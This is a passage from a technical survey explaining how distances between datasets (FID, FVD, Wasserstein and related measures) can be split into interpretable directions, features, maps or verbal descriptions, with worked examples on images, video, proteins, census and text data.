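More denoising steps improve Stable Diffusion 1.5's images, as measured by ImageReward, but Lee and Pak found that they also raise FID against COCO. Stronger guidance has the same two effects. A developer who relied on FID would choose fewer steps and get worse images.

Lee and Kim generated eight sets of images, using 15 to 50 steps, and kept the eigenvectors from the 50-step comparison fixed to follow the same directions throughout. For each direction, they fitted a line to its part of the distance as a function of the total FID. The slope is the fraction of the change in FID that occurs along that direction, and the slopes of all 2,048 directions sum to 1.

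The first eigenvector had a slope of 0.66, so about two thirds of the rise in FID occurred along it. The second and third had slopes of 0.03 and 0.02. As the number of steps grew from 15 to 50, the shift towards simple compositions increased from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations. The direction for simple composition, measured by itself, had a slope of 0.39. Composition therefore accounts for between about two fifths and two thirds of the rise, depending on how fully the first eigenvector represents composition.

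Extra steps also brought the generated images slightly closer to COCO in the minor directions, but the total does not show this improvement. For every point that FID rose, the distance rose by 1.62 along the first 440 or so eigenvectors combined and fell by 0.62 along the remaining 1,600.

COCO contains many cluttered everyday scenes, and the generated images moved further from such scenes as the images improved. The rise in FID therefore does not show that the extra steps damaged the images. Losing the clutter hardly matters to someone who wants attractive illustrations, but someone who needs artificial street scenes to train a driving system may well want it.

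Lee and Kim then examined the same six reference sets as Lee and Pak, whose simplified model could not explain why adding steps raises FID against some of them and lowers it against others. The added steps moved the mean of the generated images in a similar direction in all six cases, with pairwise cosines of 0.52 to 0.88. Along the first eigenvector, the mean moved away from COCO, Flickr30K, ImageNet and the Midjourney images, but towards the two sets of portraits. Along the minor directions, the distance fell for all six. For the Midjourney images, the two effects nearly cancelled, so FID hardly changed. The explanation fits all six cases, but they all use the same generator, and the captions differed between sets.

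### Flicker in generated video

Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) can be low for clips whose individual frames look good but whose motion does not. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, measured this weakness by damaging real clips in two ways. In one version, they warped or blurred every frame of a clip identically. In the other, they applied a new distortion of the same strength to each frame, which made the clip flicker. Single frames from the two versions were about equally bad, with FIDs differing by at most 1.1% on any of six datasets. The flicker is obvious to a viewer, but it raised FVD by only 3.6% on a set of face videos, and the largest increase, on time-lapse videos of the sky, was 35.7%.

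Ge and colleagues also showed that a video generator can get a good FVD without producing any motion. They generated 16,384 clips with a model trained on the sky videos, froze each clip by repeating its first frame 16 times, and selected 2,048 of them to minimise FVD. The selected frozen clips scored 115.6, while the model's ordinary clips scored 157.1.

Ge and colleagues traced the problem to the I3D features. I3D was trained to recognise actions, and a still picture is often enough to do that. In its training data, a saxophone appears only in the category "playing saxophone", so the network can identify the category without encoding how the musician moves. They replaced I3D with VideoMAE-v2, which first learns from unlabelled video by reconstructing hidden parts of it. When they used a version trained further on clips that differ mainly in their motion, the frozen clips scored 362.8 and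 the moving ones 174.8.

Lee and Kim used the directional distance to examine how the two feature spaces differ. They rebuilt the distorted clips from 2,048 real videos of human actions and computed two displacement matrices for each network. The matrix between the real clips and the steadily distorted ones gave the *appearance directions*, and the matrix between the steadily distorted clips and the flickering ones gave the *flicker directions*. They calculated how much of the distance between real and flickering clips lay along the first ten directions of each kind.

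| Features | Distortion | Share along appearance directions | Share along flicker directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | Motion blur | 66% | 27% |
| I3D | Warping | 65% | 50% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Motion blur | 18% | 61% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Warping | 28% | 55% |

Most of the distance lies along the flicker directions with VideoMAE-v2 features, but with I3D features most of it lies along directions that the distortion would have changed even without flicker. The formula is the same in both cases, so the weakness of FVD comes from the features.

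The two groups of directions overlap, which is why one row adds up to more than 100%. When Lee and Kim removed the overlap, the contrast between the networks remained for motion blur. For warping with I3D, which group had the larger share depended on which group they removed the overlap from, so the motion blur result is stronger evidence.

They also tested ModelScope, a text-to-video generator. With the blur directions and I3D features, 29% of its distance from real clips lay along the appearance directions and 15% along the flicker directions. With VideoMAE-v2, the shares were 9.5% and 9.6%. Together, the two groups covered only 18 to 38% of the distance, depending on the features and the distortion. Most of the difference between ModelScope's clips and real ones is unlike blur or warping, and the analysis does not identify it.

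### Regularity and missing sheets in proteins

Researchers usually judge generators of three-dimensional protein structures by *designability*. A structure is designable if one program can find an amino-acid sequence for it that a second program predicts will fold into nearly the same shape. This test favours *alpha helices*, spirals whose bonds link close neighbours in the chain, over *beta sheets*, which join strands that may lie far apart in the chain. A generator can therefore score very well while hardly ever producing a sheet. Faltings, Stark and colleagues (2025) found in *Protein FID* that about a quarter of natural structures failed the test, although 99% of structures of similar length from the generator MultiFlow had passed.

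Faltings and colleagues' Protein FID instead compares the whole set of generated structures with a set of 4,991 natural ones, using their ESM3 features. They reduced the 1,536 features to the 32 combinations that vary most, because nearly all the variation lay in a few directions and the full covariances caused numerical errors.

To find out why the generators' scores stayed high, Faltings and colleagues gave each MultiFlow structure a weight and calculated how the distance would respond to a small change in that weight. The structures that raised the distance were all large bundles of helices, which matched the known shortage of sheets. But some of these structures contained sheets, so they noted that the shortage could not fully explain the result. They also found that contacts in natural proteins span more helices and strands, an average of 7.6 compared with 3.3 for MultiFlow.

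Lee and Kim analysed 467 structures from another generator, La-Proteina. The distance was much more concentrated than for images, with 66% along the first eigenvector, 14% along the second and 4% along the third. Their dictionary for proteins contained ten geometric properties and the contrast between mostly helical and mostly sheet-like structures. The first eigenvector, which they call structural regularity, mainly reflected a lack of *coil*, the irregular stretches that belong to neither helices nor sheets (cosine 0.72). The generated structures were shifted along it by 3.2 standard deviations, towards compact and idealised shapes. The contrast between helices and sheets accounted for only 5.5% of the distance, even though 58% of the generated structures had no sheet.

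The gap between 66% and 5.5% exaggerates the case against the earlier explanation. The first eigenvector has the largest share of any direction, whereas Lee and Kim chose the contrast between helices and sheets in advance. The coil direction alone is a fairer comparison. Its cosine with the first eigenvector is 0.46 in absolute value, so it accounts for at least $0.46^2\times 66\%\approx 14\%$ of the distance. That is more than twice the share of the contrast between helices and sheets, but far less than 66%.

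The concepts are also hard to separate. Every part of a protein counts as helix, strand or coil, so more of one means less of the others. In the 32-dimensional space, the direction for more helix is nearly opposite to the direction for more coil (cosine −0.96) and to the direction from helices to sheets (−0.98). The share of the distance attributed to regularity rather than to missing sheets therefore depends partly on how we name these directions.

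The two analyses may be compatible. They used different generators, and one was a search for structures that raise the distance, while the other was a search for properties that raise it. A large bundle of helices is also very regular, so removing it could reduce the distance along the first eigenvector.

### Splitting by frequency instead

In these cases, the parts were named only after they were found. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (Veeramacheneni, Wolter and colleagues, 2023) instead uses parts whose meaning is clear from the start. The method passes each image through four filters, one that averages neighbouring pixels and three that record horizontal, vertical and diagonal changes. It then applies the same filters to the results, for four rounds in all on images of 256 by 256 pixels, which produces 256 *frequency bands* ranging from broad areas of light and dark to the finest texture. The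 *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (FWD) is the average of the Fréchet distances of the bands. It requires no trained network, so the categories of ImageNet cannot influence it.

Veeramacheneni and colleagues compared Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator builds on an ImageNet classifier, with DDGAN, which combines a GAN with a diffusion model. On celebrity faces, Projected FastGAN had the better FID, 6.36 against 7.64, even though many of its faces were visibly deformed. DDGAN had the better FWD, 0.41 against 1.39. Volunteers' judgments matched the FWD ranking, since they mistook DDGAN's faces for real ones in 32.5% of cases and Projected FastGAN's in 20.0%.

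The mix of predicted categories probably explains the FIDs. When Inception assigned ImageNet categories to the faces, the proportions for Projected FastGAN, but not for DDGAN, were close to those for the real photographs. After Veeramacheneni and colleagues retrained the classifier to recognise facial attributes, DDGAN had the better FID as well, 3.15 against 5.60 for Projected FastGAN.

A breakdown by frequency can show that a generator's fine detail is wrong while its broad shapes are right. But in the one case that Veeramacheneni and colleagues examined band by band, DDGAN had a lower distance than StyleGAN2 in every band, so the breakdown only gave the same ranking as the average. The bands also don't correspond to objects such as hats or cyclists. Because FWD fits a separate Gaussian to each band, it doesn't measure differences in how the bands vary together.

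As an overall score, FWD matched users' preferences among four versions of Stable Diffusion better than FID did. Users liked version 3.5 best and version 1.5 least. Version 3.5 also had the lowest (best) FWD, whereas version 1.5 had the lowest FID. However, FWD was worse for version 2.1 (21.2) than for version 1.5 (17.5), although users preferred 2.1.

### Unnamed directions and undetected differences

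The name of a direction depends on the dictionary. With ImageNet categories alone, the only word for the first COCO eigenvector would have been "notebook", at a cosine of 0.16. The 24 photographic concepts fit much better, but Lee and Kim had to think of them first. If a new city differs from the old one in a traffic sign that nobody put in the dictionary, the sign may well contribute to an eigenvector, but the method will describe that eigenvector with other concepts or fit it poorly. The developer can at least take a low cosine as a sign that something is missing.

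Most of the distance can also remain uninterpreted. The three eigenvectors that Lee and Kim interpreted for COCO make up 30.3% of FID. The other 69.7% is spread over 2,045 directions, an average of 0.03% each, which is too many to interpret one by one. The method works best when one difference dominates, as with the proteins.

The split also keeps FID's Gaussian approximation. The map $T$ moves points of a fitted Gaussian rather than actual photographs, so it doesn't match COCO pictures with generated ones. When FID misses a difference entirely, as with the photographs taken only at dusk and at noon, the directional distance is 0 in every direction.

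An experiment by Chen indicates how much FID can miss when two datasets have the same mean and covariance. Chen altered the features of real images in four ways, such as making their distribution lopsided or splitting it into two clumps, and restored the original mean and covariance each time. When a mildly altered set was paired with a severely altered one, FID was at least as high for the severe set in only 45 to 55% of pairs, about the same as guessing. Chen's own test ordered 83 to 100% of the pairs correctly.

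## Tracing a Wasserstein distance to features, records and groups

Unlike the directional Fréchet distance, the Wasserstein distance detects the difference when a city has photographs only from dusk and noon. But for large datasets its transport plan is too long to read, and researchers have condensed it in two ways. A method called WaX divides the distance among the matched pairs and features that contribute to it. Another method, interpretable transport maps, replaces the plan with a simpler rule, such as moving every photograph in a group by the same amount, and measures how much of the distance the rule accounts for.

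### Dividing the distance with WaX

Naumann and colleagues based WaX ("Wasserstein distances made explainable") on layer-wise relevance propagation, which explains a neural network's output by passing it backwards through the network. Each unit receives a share in proportion to its contribution, until the whole output has been divided among the input features.

A Wasserstein distance does not come from a neural network, since computing it requires a search for the cheapest plan. Naumann and colleagues therefore run the search first and then keep the optimal plan $P^*$ fixed. What remains is a calculation in two layers:

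$$z_{kl}=\lVert x_k-y_l\rVert_q,\qquad W_p=\Big(\sum_{k,l}P^*_{kl}\,z_{kl}^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The first layer computes the distance between each record $x_k$ of one dataset and each record $y_l$ of the other. The second layer combines these distances, weighting each by the mass that the transport plan sends from $x_k$ to $y_l$. The parameter $q$ sets how differences in individual features combine into a distance between records. This distance is the ordinary straight-line distance for $q=2$, the sum of the absolute differences for $q=1$, and approximately the largest absolute difference for very large $q$.

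WaX then works backwards. One rule divides the distance among the pairs, and the next divides each pair's contribution among the features $i$:

$$R_{kl}=\frac{P^*_{kl}\,z_{kl}^{\,\alpha}}{\sum_{k,l}P^*_{kl}\,z_{kl}^{\,\alpha}}\,W_p,\qquad R_i=\sum_{k,l}\frac{|x_{ki}-y_{li}|^{\beta}}{\sum_{j}|x_{kj}-y_{lj}|^{\beta}}\,R_{kl}.$$

Higher values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ concentrate the distance on fewer pairs and features. Naumann and colleagues recommend $\alpha=p$ and $\beta=\min(p+2, q)$. The fractions in each rule add up to 1, so the contributions of all pairs sum to $W_p$, as do those of all features, a property called *conservation*.

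Suppose each dataset has a single photograph, and the two differ by 3 in brightness and 4 in crowding. With $p=q=2$ the distance is 5, all of it from the only pair. Brightness contributes $9/25$ of it, or 1.8, and crowding contributes $16/25$, or 3.2. With $q=1$ the distance is 7, and the contributions are 3 and 4. The division between features therefore depends on which distance the user chose to explain.

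The four street datasets from earlier are each at a distance of 1 from the reference set. WaX attributes the whole distance to crowding for dataset B and to brightness for A, C and D. The contributions of individual records then separate A from C and D. In A, every photograph becomes brighter by 1, so all contribute equally. In C and D, each photograph's brightness changes by half its difference from the average, so a photograph with brightness 4 makes four times the average contribution and one with brightness 0 contributes nothing.

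WaX gives C and D identical contributions, because both rules use the size of a difference but not its sign. To tell them apart, the developer would have to check whether the matched photographs lie closer to average brightness or further from it. The contributions are more informative for the city photographed only at dusk and noon, where a reference photograph with brightness 0 contributes about 2.5 times the average and one with brightness 2 contributes nothing. This points to the missing photographs of medium brightness.

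### Tests against simpler methods

Naumann and colleagues first tested whether WaX finds the features that a Wasserstein distance depends on. They ranked the features by contribution, then computed the distance once with only the top few and once with everything except those few. If the ranking is good, the first distance is large and the second small. Their score averages the gap between the two over every possible number of top features. They ran the test on six tables of data with five combinations of $p$ and $q$, and compared WaX with three simpler methods:

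- *Mean shift* scores each feature by the squared difference between its two means.
- *Occlusion* removes one feature at a time and records how much the distance falls.
- *Coupling* divides the distances between matched records among the features, but always in the same way, whatever $p$ and $q$ are.

These are some of the scores, where higher is better:

| Data | $p$ | $q$ | Mean shift | Occlusion | Coupling | WaX |
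|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in mice | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Crime in US communities | 2 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Robot failures | 2 | 2 | 0.64 | 1.73 | 1.17 | 1.73 |
| Robot failures | 2 | ∞ | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.14 |
| Robot failures | 10 | 2 | 4.81 | 8.29 | −0.68 | 8.33 |

WaX had the best score or came within 0.01 of it in all 30 comparisons. It ties with coupling for $p=1$ and $q=2$ because the two methods then differ only in scale. For $p=10$, a few extreme records dominate the distance, and coupling does not adjust for this. Occlusion often came close to WaX but took about 10 to 94 times as long, because it has to solve the transport problem again for every feature.

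An explanation can account for the distance correctly and still misrepresent how the data changed. Naumann and colleagues therefore ran a second test on sensor readings for which they knew the true changes. They compared readings from one hour of the day with readings from one to six hours later, and calculated how much each feature changed within the same day. WaX received the earlier readings from some days and the later ones from other days, so its input contained no true pairs. They measured agreement by the cosine between WaX's feature contributions and the true changes, where 1 is the best value.

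| Data | Same value for every feature | Mean shift | WaX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.83–0.88 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Energy use of appliances | 0.38–0.65 | 0.28–0.54 | 0.51–0.81 |
| Household electricity | 0.84–0.94 | 0.61–0.77 | 0.83–0.88 |

On the electricity data, WaX did worse than giving every feature the same value, because the true changes were spread almost evenly over the features and WaX concentrated its attributions too much. Agreement rose to between 0.88 and 0.98 when Naumann and colleagues replaced the optimal plan with one that spreads each record's mass evenly over the whole other dataset. The problem was therefore in the plan rather than in the rules for dividing the distance.

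They also trained a classifier to tell the earlier readings from the later ones, and used its weights as contributions. Agreement with the true changes was at most 0.69 on the sensor data and as low as 0.06 for the appliances. A feature that shifts slightly but otherwise hardly varies is very useful for telling two datasets apart, although it accounts for little of the movement.

The contributions are less stable for small datasets with many features. When Naumann and colleagues resampled a table with 166 features, and 133 records on one side and 167 on the other, the contributions varied more than they did for larger tables. They recommend resampling to anyone who wants to learn about the data and not just about one computed distance.

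### Directions in place of single features

WaX can assign part of the distance to feature 1,407 of a neural network, but that feature has no name. An extension, U-WaX, divides the distance among perpendicular directions in feature space instead. It works for $p=q=2$. If $S_c^2$ is the average squared move along direction $c$ under the transport plan, the direction's contribution is

$$R_c=\frac{S_c^2}{\sum_{c'}S_{c'}^2}\,W_2 .$$

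This resembles the directional Fréchet distance, but the moves are those between actual records. The direction with the largest contribution is again the first eigenvector of a displacement matrix, which Lee and Kim compute from fitted Gaussians and Naumann and colleagues from matched pairs. To find several directions, U-WaX maximises the sum of

$$Q_c=\Big(\sum_{k,l}P^*_{kl}\,(z^c_{kl})^r\Big)^{1/r},$$

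where $z^c_{kl}$ is the length of the move from $x_k$ to $y_l$ along direction $c$. A value of $r$ above 2 favours directions in which a few pairs move very far, which helps to separate a rare difference from the main one.

Naumann and colleagues applied this to 10,000 photographs each from CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild, using CLIP features. One direction accounted for 26% of the distance. Since CLIP places words and images in the same space, they searched the 20,000 most frequent English words for those closest to that direction. They found "actresses" and the names of female celebrities on one side, and "congressman", "grandfather" and the names of male politicians on the other. The matched photographs suggested that Labeled Faces in the Wild contains fewer young women than CelebA.

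With $r=3$, 100 directions accounted for 84% of the distance. One direction corresponded to glasses, another to tennis clothes and rackets, and a third to photographs with more than one person. A developer would want to know about these specific differences, but each direction accounts for less than 1% of the distance on average, and somebody has to look through all 100. Naumann and colleagues support these names for the directions with example photographs and matching words, rather than with counts of glasses or second faces in the two collections.

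Another example used abalones, sea snails whose age can be estimated from the rings in their shells. Naumann and colleagues simulated observing one group twice, a year apart, by comparing animals with 6 to 14 rings to animals with 7 to 15. U-WaX with three directions separated growth in length, diameter and height from growth in weight, and split the weight growth into two patterns involving different parts of the body. This fits the known rule that weight rises faster than length as an animal grows. The example illustrates the method but does not test it, because there was no record of how individual animals had aged.

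In the remaining case, Naumann and colleagues used the contributions to improve a classifier. They took pictures of the same ten kinds of objects from four sources, including Amazon and a webcam, and classified each picture from one source by its nearest neighbour from another. Features that differ between the sources can mislead such a classifier, so they removed those with the largest contributions relative to their spread. They tested all 12 ordered pairs of sources with features from six networks. Removing features raised accuracy for every network, and the best results were higher than those of an earlier selection method based on optimal transport. This case is better evidence than the other two that the contributions are useful, because removing the wrong features would have lowered the accuracy.

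### Maps simple enough to read

Kulinski and Inouye explain a shift with a rule $T$ that moves each record of the reference set, so that the result resembles the other dataset. To keep the rule readable, they restrict it to a set $\Omega$ of simple maps and look for the one that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-T(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\,W_2^2\big(T(X),Y\big).$$

The first term penalises large moves, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises whatever difference remains after them. Minimising this directly would require computing a new Wasserstein distance for every candidate map. Instead, they compute the transport plan once and look for a simple map whose results lie close to the matches in that plan. They prove that the average squared gap between the map's results and those matches is never smaller than the remaining squared distance, so a small gap guarantees that little difference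 remains. *ShapShift* (2026) highlights this work among attempts to explain shifts in data, a problem that had received little attention until recently.

A *k-sparse map* changes only $k$ features:

1. Compute the mean of every feature in both datasets.
2. Select the $k$ features whose means differ most.
3. In the simple version, add the difference between the means to these features in every record. In the flexible version, give each record the values that its match in the transport plan has for these features.
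4. Leave all other features as they are.

A *k-cluster map* moves each group of records by one vector:

1. Compute the transport plan, and join each record and its match into one long list of numbers.
2. Sort these lists into $k$ groups with k-means, a standard method that puts similar lists together.
3. For each group, subtract the average of the original records from the average of their matches.
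4. Move every record by the result for the group whose centre is nearest.

Kulinski and Inouye group the pairs because grouping each dataset separately could produce groups that don't correspond. For example, one dataset might split into a large and a small group, and the other into two equal groups.

Users decide how large $k$ should be by weighing simplicity against a score called *PercentExplained*:

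$$\mathrm{PE}=\frac{W_2^2(X,Y)-W_2^2(T(X),Y)}{W_2^2(X,Y)} .$$

The share of the shift that a map explains is 0% if the map leaves every record in place and 100% if the moved records coincide with the other dataset. For the photographs with brightness 1, 2 and 3 and those with 2, 4 and 6, adding the difference in means, 2, to each value in the first set lowers the squared distance from 4.67 to 0.67. Describing the new city as "brighter by 2" therefore explains about 86% of the shift.

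### Income, comments and hospital images

Kulinski and Inouye used k-cluster maps to compare men and women in 1994 US census data by age, years of education and whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Comparing the means shows that high incomes were about 20 percentage points less common among women. With four clusters, the largest gap was among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where nearly 100% of the men had a high income, compared with 38% of the matched women.

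But income is one of the three features that formed the groups, so this group brings together men who already earned a lot. The gap of about 62 points therefore isn't the income difference between men and women of the same age and education. The map shows where to look for that disparity, but a researcher would have to compare all middle-aged graduates to measure it.

The k-sparse maps explained differences between online comments from CivilComments, a dataset with labels for toxicity and for the people a comment mentions. Each of nearly 30,000 words was a feature. Comparing the means gives a list of all these words with no obvious place to stop, whereas a k-sparse map gives a short list and its PercentExplained. With ten words, the two versions reached these values:

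| Comparison | Simple version | Flexible version |
|---|---|---|
| Comments about women and about men | 2.8% | 16.8% |
| Non-toxic and toxic comments about women | 0.3% | 10.5% |
| Non-toxic and toxic comments about men | 0.4% | 12.3% |

In the first comparison, adding "man" and "men" and removing "woman" already explained 10.8% in the flexible version. The toxic comments contained fewer plurals such as "men" and more singulars such as "man". Kulinski and Inouye conclude that toxic comments are more likely to target individuals than groups.

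The flexible version explains more because each comment takes the values of its own match. The list names the ten words but not how the change in one word depends on the rest of the comment, so that part of the explanation is found only in the transport plan. Even this version leaves 83% of the shift between comments about women and men unexplained. Maps that use few features explain more when the data has few features to begin with. On a table of tumour samples with nine features, the simple version explained about half the shift from benign to malignant tumours with four features and nearly 80% with all nine.

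Neither kind of map helps much with images, because individual pixels mean little. Kulinski and Inouye instead trained a network to translate images from one dataset into the style of another, and displayed each original beside its translation. With tissue images from five hospitals, the pairs showed that each hospital stained its samples to a characteristic strength. On celebrity faces, such a network could turn blond hair brown but could not make people with a fringe look bald, so anyone relying on those pairs would miss the larger difference.

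### Do the maps capture only mean shifts?

Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) object in *What is different between these datasets?* that this approach explains only shifts in group means and needs two datasets of the same size. Equal size does not seem strictly necessary, since Kulinski and Inouye compared 443 benign tumours with 239 malignant ones. The objection about group means is more serious.

Babbar and colleagues tested k-cluster maps on two simulated datasets, each with six groups of points. The group centres lay on a circle of radius 10 in the first dataset and radius 20 in the second. When every group had 60 points in both datasets, the map moved each group outwards almost perfectly. When the centres stayed the same but the groups in the second dataset had random sizes, the map became unreadable. If a group shrinks from 60 points to 20, the transport plan has to send the other 40 to different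 groups, and no single vector describes all those moves. Babbar and colleagues describe the same change clearly by counting the points near each centre.

This experiment shows that the maps perform poorly when groups change in size, but it does not test a change in spread. As an example of that, suppose that in the street photographs the standard deviation of brightness rises from 2 to 3 with the mean unchanged, as in dataset D, and mean crowding rises by 0.1. The squared distance is 1.01, of which brightness accounts for 1. A k-sparse map with $k=1$ selects crowding, the only feature whose mean differs, and explains 1% of the shift. Selecting brightness in the flexible version would explain 99%.

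The algorithm can therefore overlook the main difference, but this is easy to fix. In their appendix, Kulinski and Inouye prove that the best features for the flexible version are those with the largest average squared difference between records and their matches. That rule would rank brightness first. Their experiment on comments seems to have used something closer to this rule, since the word lists for the two versions differ from the fifth word on, and selecting words by their means would have given both versions the same list.

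A k-cluster map can explain much of a change in spread, even when the overall mean stays the same. Suppose only the spread of brightness changes, and $k=2$. The algorithm splits the scenes into a darker and a brighter half, then moves the first down and the second up by about 0.8, which explains 64% of the shift. The developer would read that dark scenes are darker and bright scenes brighter in the new city, which is a fair summary. More groups would explain more of the shift but take longer to read.

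PercentExplained gives some protection against a poor map, because a developer who saw a score of 1% would not accept crowding as the explanation. But as Kulinski and Inouye acknowledge, the score shows only how much the map misses, not what it misses.

### Units, least movement and causes

Both methods depend on the units of the features. If the developer measures crowding in units one tenth as large, the pair that differed by 3 and 4 now differs by 3 and 40. WaX then assigns 99% of the distance to crowding, up from 64%, although the streets are the same. In larger datasets, the new units can also change which photographs the plan matches. Naumann and colleagues rescaled every feature in their tables to a standard deviation of 1 for this reason, and Kulinski and Inouye did the same with the census data before forming groups. Rescaling gives a typical variation in each feature equal weight,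 which is a sensible default but may not reflect what matters for driving.

The plan is based on the assumption that records moved as little as possible. Kulinski and Inouye defend this assumption as a preference for simplicity, but it can be wrong. *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport* (Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) compared the weekly positions of migrating birds in North America in autumn. The birds mostly fly south, but the ordinary plan included many moves from east to west because it was based on straight-line distance, regardless of direction.

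Their remedy, ReshapeOT, uses a few records whose true moves are known. It collects these moves in a matrix $\Sigma$, built like the displacement matrix, and replaces the ordinary distance with

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}(I+\eta\Sigma)^{-1}(x-y)} .$$

The method penalizes moves less when they follow the directions that the known records took, and $\eta$ controls by how much. Given the tracks of four birds, a version that allows curved routes produced a plan that ran mainly from north to south. This is plausible, but it isn't an independent check because the four tracks supplied the direction.

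When Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues added five true pairs to the appliance sensor data, the agreement between WaX and the true changes rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.89–0.93. When they linked the same records at random, agreement reached only 0.70–0.82, so most of the gain came from the correct pairs. A sizeable part of the error in the earlier WaX results can therefore come from the transport plan. The developer comparing photographs of two cities has no true pairs to add, however, because the photographs of the second city are not changed versions of photographs of the first.

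Computing the plan also limits how large the datasets can be, because the time it takes grows at least with the square of the number of records. Kulinski and Inouye consider their methods practical only for thousands of records.

Readers may also think a map shows what causes a difference. Kulinski and Inouye warn that their explanations probably show only correlations, which hidden factors may explain. The census map turns men's records into women's, but it does not predict what a particular man would earn as a woman. Likewise, WaX might assign most of the distance between two cities' images to brightness because the company photographed one city in summer and the other in winter. Photographing one of them again half a year later would then remove the difference, but a developer who thought it was a property of the city might buy different cameras.

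### Comparing datasets neuron by neuron

Most of these difficulties come from matching whole records. Ramtoula, Gadd and colleagues (2023), in *Visual DNA*, avoid it by comparing one feature at a time. They pass all images of a dataset through a trained network and draw a histogram of the values that each neuron, a single unit of the network, produces. They then compute the Wasserstein distance with $p=1$ between the two histograms $H_n$ and $H'_n$ of each neuron $n$, and add the results:

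$$D=\sum_n w_n\,W_1(H_n,H'_n).$$

With equal weights $w_n$, this is an average over all neurons. Each term is one neuron's contribution to the total, so dividing the total among features requires no further method. The values of a single neuron can be sorted, so the computation doesn't require searching for a transport plan.

The histograms keep some information that FID discards. They would reveal the missing photographs of medium brightness if a neuron responded to brightness, because they record the whole range of values, not just the mean and variance. They also include the value at every position in an image, so they distinguish a strong response in one place from a weak response everywhere, a difference that FID hides by averaging over positions. The histograms for a dataset of any size take up less than 15 megabytes.

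Comparing neurons separately also requires fewer images. When Ramtoula and colleagues compared two large collections of photographs, their distance settled after about 400 images and the Fréchet distance after 10,000.

The weights can be trained to ignore a chosen difference. Ramtoula and colleagues split CelebA into faces with and without each of 40 attributes, such as hats or smiles. For each attribute, they trained the weights to make the distance ignore it but still respond to the others. On average, this removed 95.5% of the distance due to the chosen attribute and changed the distances for the other attributes by 9.6%. With the Fréchet distance, they could weight only whole layers of the network, and the figures were 20.0% and 16.7%. A version that fitted a Gaussian to each neuron did nearly as well as the histograms, so the gain came mainly from treating neurons separately. A developer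 could use such weights to compare the traffic in two cities while ignoring the weather.

Ramtoula and colleagues also tested whether the distance predicts which dataset is best for training. They used accuracy figures for a network that labels every pixel of an image, trained separately on each of seven datasets, several of them street scenes, and tested on all seven. For each test set, they compared the ranking of training sets by distance with the ranking by accuracy. The average accuracy loss from misplaced datasets was 0.76 points with the histograms, 1.66 with the Fréchet distance on the same features, and about 15 with a random order. With features from networks trained for the labelling task itself, the loss with the histograms rose to at least 6.85 points, so this result also depends heavily on the extractor.

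The contributions still come from neurons, not named properties. To find the neurons that respond to hats, Ramtoula and colleagues needed photographs labelled for hats, so the method cannot name a difference that nobody has labelled. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things. When the researchers used the 20 neurons most sensitive to hats to search for faces similar to a given one, most, but not all, of the results were right.

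The separate histograms also don't capture relationships between neurons. One neuron could measure brightness and another the number of pedestrians. If the two datasets differed only in how these are correlated, both pairs of histograms would match and the distance would be 0. The Fréchet distance and a transport plan between whole records would both show the difference.

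## Describing differences between datasets in words

A developer can do little with a neuron or a direction in feature space until somebody has named it. Another group of methods starts with descriptions in words. A model takes samples from both datasets and generates candidate statements, such as "people wearing work vests", and a second step checks each statement on the full datasets. For images, researchers call this task *set difference captioning*. The dataset of interest is the *target set*, and a correct statement is true of more records in the target set than in the reference set.

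Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, call the gap between the two shares the *validity* of a statement $h$:

$$V(h)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in A}[T(h,x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\in B}[T(h,x)] .$$

Here $A$ is the target set, $B$ is the reference set, and $T(h,x)$ is how certain people are, from 0 to 1, that the statement $h$ is true of record $x$. If 12% of pedestrians in the new city and 3% in the old city wear work vests, the validity of "people wearing work vests" is 0.09.

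A statement can have a validity of 1 and still be useless. For example, "achieves higher scores" is true of a target set of essays with high marks, but it doesn't help a teacher who wants to understand their style. Zhong and colleagues therefore gave the language model the user's goal along with the texts. They rated 79% of the resulting statements as directly relevant, compared with 52% when the model was not given the goal.

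Comparing two sets also keeps the description short. Truetsch and colleagues note that a description of a single set of driving images is either trivial ("there are cars") or endless. Unlike naming directions with CLIP, the method needs no list of concepts written in advance.

### From sentences to photographs

The two-step design comes from *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* by Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022). Their *proposer* was GPT-3, a language model that could read only about 2,000 word pieces at a time. They showed it five sentences from each dataset and had it complete a sentence about how one group differs from the other. They collected 60 candidate descriptions from 30 different selections of sentences. A second model then read 400 random pairs, each with one sentence from each dataset, and judged whether the candidate fitted the first sentence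 better than the second. This second step, now usually called the *ranker*, sorted the candidates by how well they distinguished the sentences in each pair.

The researchers tested the method on 54 pairs of text collections whose differences people had already described. They counted a success if one of the five best statements meant the same, or nearly the same, as a human description. A smaller version of GPT-3 without special training or a ranker succeeded in 7% of cases. Training it for the task and adding the ranker raised this to 61%, and using the largest GPT-3 raised it to 76%.

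Some of the statements corrected what researchers believed about their data. Several groups had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The method described the two halves as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries of films, which is how the makers of SUBJ had collected them. In a dataset of spam messages, the method found that spam contained more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues then gave ten of their own work messages with links to a classifier trained on that dataset. The classifier marked all ten as spam, but none of them once the links were gone, which shows that the difference affected a model's behaviour.

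Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, applied the design to images in a system called VisDiff. One model captioned 20 images from each set, GPT-4 read the captions and proposed ten differences, and CLIP ranked the proposals by scoring them on all images. They ran the proposal step three times, with new samples each time. On the hardest 50 pairs of image sets in their benchmark, such as people practising yoga and people meditating in the mountains, the first difference listed was right in 61% of cases, and at least one of the first five was right in 80%. Without this ranking, the figures fell to 54% and 68%.

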